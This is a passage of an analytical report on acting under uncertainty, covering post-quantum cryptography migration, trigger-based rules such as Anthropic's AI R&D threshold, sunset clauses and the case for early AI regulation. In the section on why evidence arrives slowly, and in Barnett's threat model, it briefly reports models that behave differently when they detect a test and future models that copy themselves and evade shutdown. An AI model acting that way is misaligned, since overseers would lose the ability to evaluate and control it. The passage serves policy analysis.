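These delays underlie a complaint by Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, about the NSA's announcement, which told operators to speed up "immediately". In *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), he points out that the six steps will take months or years, and that some cannot start until others finish. He cites a consultancy's count that only 16 post-quantum products had the current certification by September. He thinks agencies should "immediately begin" by securing money, leadership and an inventory, but that trying to "immediately finish" would lead them to install methods on equipment that cannot run them and cause outages.

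Dalton criticizes the headline more than the advice, which he considers good. The NSA asked for a faster migration, not an immediate one, and the head of Britain's NCSC asked most users for "a measured approach", as Otto reported. But a frightened executive may read only the headline. A bank that switched off its old encryption before its branches could use the replacement would guarantee a failure now to avoid an attack that might be years away.

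### Moving to the wrong replacement

An organisation that moves very early may also choose a method that later fails. NIST accepted 69 candidates into its post-quantum competition in 2017 and had selected four for standardisation by July 2022. Two other candidates that came close to selection turned out to be weak.

Rainbow was one of the last three signature methods in the main competition. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, published an attack that could recover a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a key exchange method with attractively small keys, reached the next round of evaluation that July. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE had stood unbroken since 2011, and their attack used a theorem from 1997.

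A company that had replaced RSA with either method in 2021 would have made itself less safe and then had to pay for a second migration. Breaking RSA requires a large quantum computer, but a laptop would have been enough to break Rainbow. Waiting during NIST's long evaluation was therefore useful, because people were learning in the meantime.

AI models are now speeding up the discovery of weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to tell whether two many-dimensional grids are the same grid in disguise. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's grid that no one had exploited. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and its human supervisor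 was not a specialist in this kind of mathematics.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. The designers could restore the intended security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Matthew Green judged on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that HAWK was now very unlikely to become a standard.

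Green was struck that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of familiar tools. Other public-key methods may have similar weaknesses, because few people have studied them closely. He still thought the timing was good, since cryptographers were still choosing replacements. Finding a flaw in a candidate before it is adopted makes some work for its designers but spares everyone another migration.

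In the same project, Claude made an attack on a weakened, seven-round version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack does not work on the full cipher, which uses ten rounds of scrambling.

### The attack on structured lattices

The lattice papers of 30 November were more worrying than HAWK because they concerned methods already in use. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that by December, most web servers and browsers supported ML-KEM, as did the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

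Both standards hide secrets in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose someone chooses secret numbers x and y and publishes equations such as 3x + 5y = 12, with a small random error added to each right-hand side. Two exact equations would reveal x and y. With hundreds of unknowns and an error in every equation, nobody has found a practical way to recover the secret numbers. The real calculations also keep only remainders, as RSA does. Geometrically, solving the equations means finding the grid point, or lattice point, nearest to a given position.

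A system with 256 equations and 256 unknowns needs 65,536 coefficients. Structured lattices derive every row from the first, so they need only 256. This makes keys much smaller but gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Anthropic's papers describe a quantum algorithm that exploits it.

The algorithm is faster than older attacks only when the repeating blocks are enormous. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps, where n is the block size, and the new one takes 2 to the power 16 × (log₂ n)². At a block size of 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰²⁴, which is far slower. At 65,536, the old attack takes 2³²⁷⁶⁸ steps and the new one only 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256 and gain strength by using more of them.

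Anthropic had shown drafts on 16 November to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method.

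The group advised organisations to continue migrating, because breaking the old systems takes a far smaller quantum computer than breaking the new ones. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of quantum operations, or somewhat more than 2³⁰, while the lattice attack would still take more than 2¹⁰⁰ even if someone improved it by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

That argument does not show that the standards will remain safe. The group expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will matter at the sizes people use. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. The group therefore recommends using the highest security level each application can support. It also wants NIST to standardise methods with different mathematical foundations, even if they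 are less efficient. NIST has already chosen one backup for key exchange, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes.

Organisations that already use the lattice standards have little reason to rush any changes. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, thinks they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a rushed change than by keeping their current keys.

### Using two methods together

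A hybrid combines two methods so that an attacker must break both. In TLS 1.3, the browser sends one public value for an elliptic-curve exchange and another for ML-KEM, and the server replies with a value for each. Both sides then compute two shared secrets and mix them into a single key, which an attacker cannot work out from only one of the secrets.

Hybrids have already prevented one mistake from doing harm. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections, always together with an elliptic curve. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break the elliptic curve to read them.

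For key exchange, a hybrid adds very little data. The figures below are for versions of similar strength, except that the elliptic curve is somewhat weaker against ordinary computers and offers no protection against a large quantum computer.

| Key exchange | Mathematical basis | Bytes exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| X25519 | Elliptic curve | 64 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattice | 2,272 |
| X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | Both | 2,336 |
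| HQC-3 | Error-correcting codes | About 13,500 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Unstructured lattice | About 31,400 |

Adding the old method to ML-KEM increases the data sent by 3 percent, and the extra calculation takes well under a thousandth of a second on a modern processor. Replacing ML-KEM with an unstructured lattice method would increase the data almost fourteenfold. A web page can easily handle the larger amount, but a battery-powered sensor on a slow radio link may not be able to.

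The larger drawback of hybrids is complexity. Engineers must write and test two methods and the code that joins them, and may later need another migration to remove the old method. Vought allows agencies to use hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Hybrid signatures are more awkward than hybrid key exchange, since every certificate in a chain may need two signatures and the recipient must check both. The second signature adds to the size of ML-DSA signatures, which are already large at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, more than the 1 to 2 kilobytes given in Vought's memorandum.

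How much a hybrid helps depends on which failure occurs. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a quantum computer will break elliptic curves while a secret still matters, and a 5 percent chance that someone will find an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers. ML-KEM alone has a 5 percent chance of failing. A hybrid of the two fails only if both are broken, which has a 1.5 percent chance if the two events are independent.

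The usual hybrid would not protect against a practical version of Anthropic's attack, because that attack needs a large quantum computer, which would also break the hybrid's elliptic curve. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining methods with different foundations. Both methods would have to be post-quantum to protect against this attack, such as ML-KEM with HQC. The weaknesses disclosed in December are another reason not to rely too much on the elliptic curve.

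### Making the next replacement cheaper

Crypto-agility is useful after any encryption method fails. Vought describes several ways to achieve it. Programmers can call a shared library instead of writing a particular algorithm into each program, and can let administrators choose the algorithm in a settings file. Two computers can negotiate which method to use when they connect. Systems that store keys must also be able to hold new kinds of keys.

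Hardware needs spare capacity as well. The NSA advises buyers to look for enough processing power and memory to run future algorithms. A controller with just enough memory for a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature cannot accept a larger ML-DSA signature, however well its software is designed. Buyers pay for the spare capacity in every device, although many devices will never use it.

Attackers can also exploit the ability to switch between methods. In 2015 researchers showed that they could trick many web servers into using weak keys left over from US export rules of the 1990s. The servers still supported those keys for old software, though almost nobody needed them. An agile system must therefore let administrators disable methods as well as add them.

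Whether agility is worth its price depends on how likely another replacement is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will have to change its encryption again within ten years, at a cost of $100 million in a rigid system or $20 million in an agile one. Agility would save $8 million on average, so the company should pay up to that amount for it, or more if a slow replacement would also expose its data. The failures of SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK do not establish the 10 percent figure, because all three were candidates and NIST's final standards had survived more scrutiny. But the lattice papers make a figure close to zero harder to defend.

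## Rules that take effect when a warning sign appears

Governments can prepare a response to a danger without setting a date for using it, as a company does when it makes its encryption easy to replace. They decide now what they will do, and a trigger, an observable condition fixed in advance, determines when they do it. For example, one adviser on the 1976 swine flu programme suggested storing the vaccine until a clearer warning appeared. A trigger keeps much of the option value of waiting, provided the warning comes early enough to complete the response in time.

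### The Thames Estuary plan

In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed about 300 people in England. The Thames Barrier, London's main defence against another surge, came into use almost thirty years later, in 1982. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning London's flood defences for the rest of the century. It had to allow for similar delays without knowing how fast the sea would rise. It expected a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but also considered an extreme rise in water levels of 2.7 metres. Building for the extreme at once might waste billions of pounds, but defences built only for the expected rise might prove too low, with no time left to replace them.

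The agency's 2012 plan, Thames Estuary 2100, sets out several routes instead of choosing between these futures. The routes include raising the existing walls, improving the barrier and building a new one further downstream. Almost any route would benefit from some early work, such as maintaining the walls and reserving land beside them. For the later steps, planners estimate the water level at which the present defences will no longer be good enough, then count back the time needed to build the next ones to work out when to start. This method is called adaptive planning.

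Suppose, with invented numbers, that the barrier can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and that replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres during the work, so the city must decide to replace the barrier by the time the sea has risen 35 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, it must decide by 20 centimetres. If the city planned for the slower rate and got the faster one, it would have only 15 years to finish the replacement.

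The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. It reviews the plan regularly, and a 2023 update moved the date for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The decision on the barrier's future is due by 2040 so that the work can finish by 2070.

Even these indicators need interpretation. Engineers worry about the barrier's reliability if it has to close more than about 50 times a year. It closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, and only once the next winter. An automatic rule based on a single year's closures could have triggered a very expensive project because of one wet winter.

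### Where the trigger has to sit

The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, but some measures of AI capability grow by doubling, so the trigger must be set much further below the danger level. Suppose a capability doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at level D. One doubling before the danger, it is at half of D, and two doublings before, it is at a quarter. If the whole response takes L months, the trigger must fire L months before the danger, when the capability is at D × 2^(−L/d).

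If d is 4 and L is 12, the capability doubles three times during the response, so the trigger must fire at one eighth of the danger level. These numbers are illustrative. A real doubling time can come from the "time horizon" that METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI, estimates for each model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled every 7 months on METR's older estimate and about every 3.5 months among more recent models.

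| Doubling time | Response takes 4 months | Response takes 12 months | Response takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 45% of the danger level | 9% | 0.9% |
| 4 months | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 months | 67% | 30% | 9% |

If a response takes 12 months, an official using the older estimate would have set its trigger at 30 percent of the danger level. At the faster pace, the capability would reach the danger level six months after passing the trigger, when the response was only half finished.

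L has to cover the whole response, including the time it takes to notice that the trigger has fired. If developers test their models only every four months, the response could start four months late, so the trigger should move from one eighth to one sixteenth of the assumed danger level. If the real danger starts at half the assumed level, a trigger at one eighth gives 8 months' warning instead of 12.

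A trigger this low is hard to defend politically, because it takes effect while the models are still far from dangerous and many people will call it a false alarm. Officials can reduce this problem by responding in stages. Drafting emergency powers and hiring inspectors might take a year but cost little, so both can start at one eighth of the danger level. A restriction that takes only four months once the inspectors are in place can wait until half the danger level, when the evidence is better. Preparing early shortens the later delay, which was the difficulty in the earlier example of protection that took too long to install.

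### If-then commitments

AI companies have used triggers since September 2023, when Anthropic adopted the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under a 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or had the stricter safeguards required after passing one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar policies. Such promises are known as if-then commitments because they require a company to take a certain measure if a model reaches a certain capability.

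An if-then commitment doesn't depend on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in two years and someone who expects it in thirty can agree to the same rule, and the second person expects the rule to be little burden. But they must agree on what counts as dangerous. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. The paper adds that AI companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

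They therefore want states to harmonise, verify and enforce the companies' commitments, because a company under pressure from rivals is likely to abandon a promise that costs it sales. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that states also bind themselves, with ministries, courts and regulators setting triggers for their own use of AI. A pattern of incidents, for example, would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and an office would struggle to carry out an automatic suspension if it had already dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

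### Preparing responses instead of predicting events

A state can't carry out its planned response to a warning sign without people, money and legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should concentrate on these and spend less effort ranking dangers by likelihood. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what people fear from AI.

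Their alternative, capability-based planning, comes from defence and homeland security. "Capability" here means what a government can do, not what a model can do. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what a government would have to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, who would notice? Which agency would be in charge, and could it legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down? Officials can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

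Mengesha and colleagues tried this on four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. They listed 65 government capabilities and rated 13 of them, all but one of which needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that all were ready would be 28 percent.

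Coordination, such as mobilising institutions and acting with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the paper tested. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed AI system. The paper concludes that a government could start with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept, for example by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis.

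In this small pilot, the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgment, and they describe the rankings as tentative. Naming a lead institution takes few enough resources that the advice is still worth following. The researchers also acknowledge that the method covers what a state should be able to do but doesn't specify triggers for when to pay for it. The two approaches are complementary, because a state that has already prepared its response has a smaller L and can wait for stronger evidence.

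### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, capabilities could double faster and faster, leaving less time for every other response. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two, separating AI that could do the work of a junior researcher from AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

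Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets two conditions for its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

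In its public risk report for August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in a confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up there at slightly under two and thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the confidential version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

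Anthropic then invited METR to investigate. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks investigating and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

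Anthropic had already warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Relying on expectations is sound in principle, because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling in speed has used up some of the time it needed to respond. But an outsider can check an observation more easily than an expectation, and here people disagreed even about the observation. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, though it agreed that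 the risk of catastrophe from them was low. If they had, the declaration came almost four months late, which is about the time of one doubling at the recent pace.

The differences between "Not yet by a factor of 2", 1.97 and "about twice" are well within the margin of error. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, whoever interprets the indicator largely decides whether the threshold has been met. Outsiders could not make that judgment themselves because many of the relevant models were unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

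The second condition is even harder to judge. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its experimental compute to match, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, it would rise only 1.46 times. Tadepalli calculates that, after allowing for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

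The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 might be the same improvement happening later. This is a serious alternative explanation for the public data, but METR relied mostly on evidence that outsiders have not seen, so outsiders cannot tell whether that evidence rules it out.

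### How triggers fail, and what can be done

Nobody could measure the indicator in the threshold case precisely, and measurement may get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A policy can say in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. If it takes effect as soon as the upper end of the confidence interval passes two, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is enough to trigger it. If the lower end must pass two, the same data fall well short. The first rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better measurements. It will also produce more false alarms, and a very imprecise test would trigger it permanently.

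Regulators could also base a trigger on how fast researchers work. On Cotra's rough model, researchers must work four to nine times faster before overall progress doubles, because progress also depends on computing power. This trigger would therefore fire sooner than one based on overall progress. However, researchers' speed is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such surveys are weak evidence. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey for a small sample and poor framing, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

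A company can also change its thresholds as it approaches them. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, nine months before it declared this threshold met. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, fixing shortcomings and making its decisions more transparent. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the new version makes any slowdown depend on rivals also taking verifiable measures. According to critics of the change, the original commitment to pause had no such condition. The November declaration therefore served as a warning but did not oblige Anthropic to stop.

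A legislature could put the threshold in law, or require a company to give notice and get an outside body's consent before loosening it. Either rule would make it harder for a company to revise the threshold for its own convenience, but would also slow down good revisions. The Environment Agency changed its dates in 2023 because it had new information, and an AI threshold written that year would probably measure the wrong thing by now. A reasonable compromise would let companies tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after a delay.

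A company that checks its own indicator has an interest in the result. Reporting that the indicator has crossed its threshold may bring regulation, but before a stock market listing it may also impress investors, so the company could be biased in either direction. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it did its work at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. In November it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was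 to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing the methods could speed up what the threshold is meant to detect. A government could instead give a second team of evaluators a legal right to see everything in confidence, so that the public would at least know whether two independent groups agreed. But few people outside the companies have the skills for this work, and many of those who do used to work there or may want to. A government hoping to win a technological race might not be impartial either.

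Better judges would not help if a capability jumped past the trigger between two tests. If the trigger were set at one eighth of the danger level, a model at one tenth would not set it off, and a successor ten times as capable would already be dangerous. To catch such jumps, developers can test models during training and pause after each fixed increase in computing power until the results are in. This works less well now that much of the improvement comes after the main training, from further training and from letting models reason for longer. Xavier therefore warns against tying rules to training scale alone.

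Acceleration also shortens the warning. If three successive doublings took 4, 3 and 2 months instead of 4 each, a trigger set at one eighth of the dangerous level would give nine months' warning instead of twelve. Where a jump could be catastrophic, officials have to put some protection in place before any trigger fires, based on the evidence they have.

### Sunset and review clauses

Unlike a trigger, a sunset clause lets a measure take effect at once and ends it on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a precaution costs 10 a year and legislators would take ten years to repeal it if it proved useless. A three-year sunset would cut the waste from 100 to 30. The clause also gives the measure's supporters a reason to collect evidence, since they will have to defend it at renewal.

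Legislators do not always reconsider a measure when it is due to expire. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A measure may also lapse because legislators are deadlocked, even though the danger remains. A review clause is usually safer when the harm would be irreversible, because the measure stays in force while officials re-examine it, though they can complete the review and change nothing.

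The interval between reviews should depend on how fast the technology changes. The Environment Agency can wait years between reviews because sea level rises only a few centimetres in that time. A capability that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, so a rule reviewed every two years could be badly out of date for most of its life. Xavier suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public bodies. That matches the pace better, but a legislature could hardly rewrite a statute that often. It could leave the thresholds to a regulator and still decide whether the regulator's powers should continue.

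## Whether to act early on advanced AI

A review clause is useful only if officials know more by the time of the review, and with advanced AI they can't count on that. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

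More than 100 experts worked on the report, which makes no policy recommendations. The dilemma it describes resembles Collingridge's. He worried about technologies becoming entrenched, but here a bad rule can become entrenched too.

### Why the evidence is slow to arrive

Tests before release are a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The tuned models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, yet scored about as well on standard tests. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

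AI companies hold much of the other evidence. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their unreleased models perform, and they have commercial reasons to keep this private. Governments will not get this information just by waiting. If officials want to know more in two years, they may have to require disclosure now, which would make waiting more useful.

Companies face the same dilemma. In 2025 several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added extra safeguards when they released the models, without waiting for proof of the danger.

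### Irreversible harm and slow laws

The case for acting early has three premises: AI could do irreversible harm, it improves faster than legislatures can act, and governments are losing the means to restrain it.

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and people can copy it like any other file. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the problem begins before release, because ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many machines. A company could delete a dangerous model, but it could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Barnett also considers future models that could copy themselves to new computers and evade attempts to shut them down. Even switching off the global internet might not stop them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence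 Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development.

This is good evidence that creating or releasing a model can be irreversible, but irreversible harm also requires a model capable of causing it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time could not escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" models is also very broad, since it includes any model that could substantially help to develop a harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so.

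Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of the argument from speed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares legislatures to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the software at the big AI companies. Congress can take almost that long to pass a law. If a law takes three years, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about 35-fold in that time at METR's older doubling time of 7 months, and more than 1,000-fold at the recent doubling time of 3.5 months.

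Amodei accepts that speed is also a reason not to write detailed rules too early. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that future models might help people make biological weapons or might themselves act dangerously, but it did not know how these risks would appear or how best to test for them. Amodei says that under rigid safety requirements, 95 percent of the compliance work can easily go to things that turn out to matter very little, and that Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary policy. A company can rewrite such a policy much more easily than a legislature can a law. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first.

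Amodei now wants binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier AI could threaten the computer security of banks and infrastructure. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block models that pose an unacceptable risk. He compares this to aviation regulation. He thinks much stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but adds, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

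Amodei favors regulating once a danger has a definite shape, which avoids many useless rules but loses time. He estimates that the measures governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. He also has a commercial interest, since binding tests would cost Anthropic money but might cost smaller rivals proportionally more.

### How governments could lose the means of restraint

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He imagines an agreement that bans training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Countries would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and inspect one another. People could continue using existing models. The agreement focuses on training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000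 chips, but running one takes only a few.

Barnett identifies 15 developments that would weaken such an agreement and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Operators learn to deceive chip monitors | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Training methods become more efficient; new methods need less training compute |
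| Dangerous models | | | A developer creates one, releases one, or releases one that can run autonomously |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states do not enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or war breaks out | |

The political obstacles are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A new government can accept inspections that its predecessor refused, but a better training method can't be made unknown once researchers have learned it. These are one researcher's judgements, and political obstacles may still last for decades even if leaders could remove them.

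The timing is uncertain because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that inspectors can find any cluster of more than 100. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would be enough to train such a model after a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster one.

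For now, a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how much spread would be too much, and sees no clear point of no return. He therefore recommends acting early with measures he considers fairly cheap. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. He cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

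This is an option-value argument, and it is strongest for the chips. However, none of Barnett's five measures slows the improvement of training methods or stops a company from creating a dangerous model, and he thinks both are almost impossible to reverse. The measures would keep the option of restraint open for longer, but perhaps not much longer. Governments would also need to know when to use that option. If they cannot recognise a point of no return, they will have to rely on triggers set well short of it, which will bring false alarms.

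### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known case against drastic early action. It describes current AI as a normal technology, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future and recommends treating it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the idea that AI resembles a separate species that may soon become superintelligent.

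Some researchers expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings. Laws and caution slow adoption further in fields such as medicine.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, as Wildavsky did for technology in general. They would put most defences against misuse outside the AI model. An email provider can block fraudulent messages without knowing whether an AI model wrote them, and a laboratory supplier can check who is ordering dangerous materials. Such defences also work against people who use no AI. Their other main goal is to reduce uncertainty, which fits well with disclosure rules.

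Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a summary of *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be normal. The main problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality, and they say that restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would enrich those companies, make everyone else more dependent on them, and create single points of failure. Bengio and colleagues, including Kapoor, make a similar observation about today's market, where a flaw in one widely used model can affect hospitals, banks and schools at the same time.

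In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply to readers who took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They were surprised that many people moved towards their view after the disappointment of OpenAI's GPT-5. They doubt that people had good evidence for their earlier view of where AI is heading if one product could change it. By the same reasoning, one spectacular success would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

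Slow adoption protects people from some harms much better than others. A hospital may need years to adopt AI, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) would therefore base security measures on what models can do before release, and policies on jobs mainly on observed changes in work and wages. They add, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, that an ability shown in a test may give attackers little advantage if other barriers remain. They also warn that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to build, so a government has to prepare them early even if it waits to use them.

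### What early rules can cost

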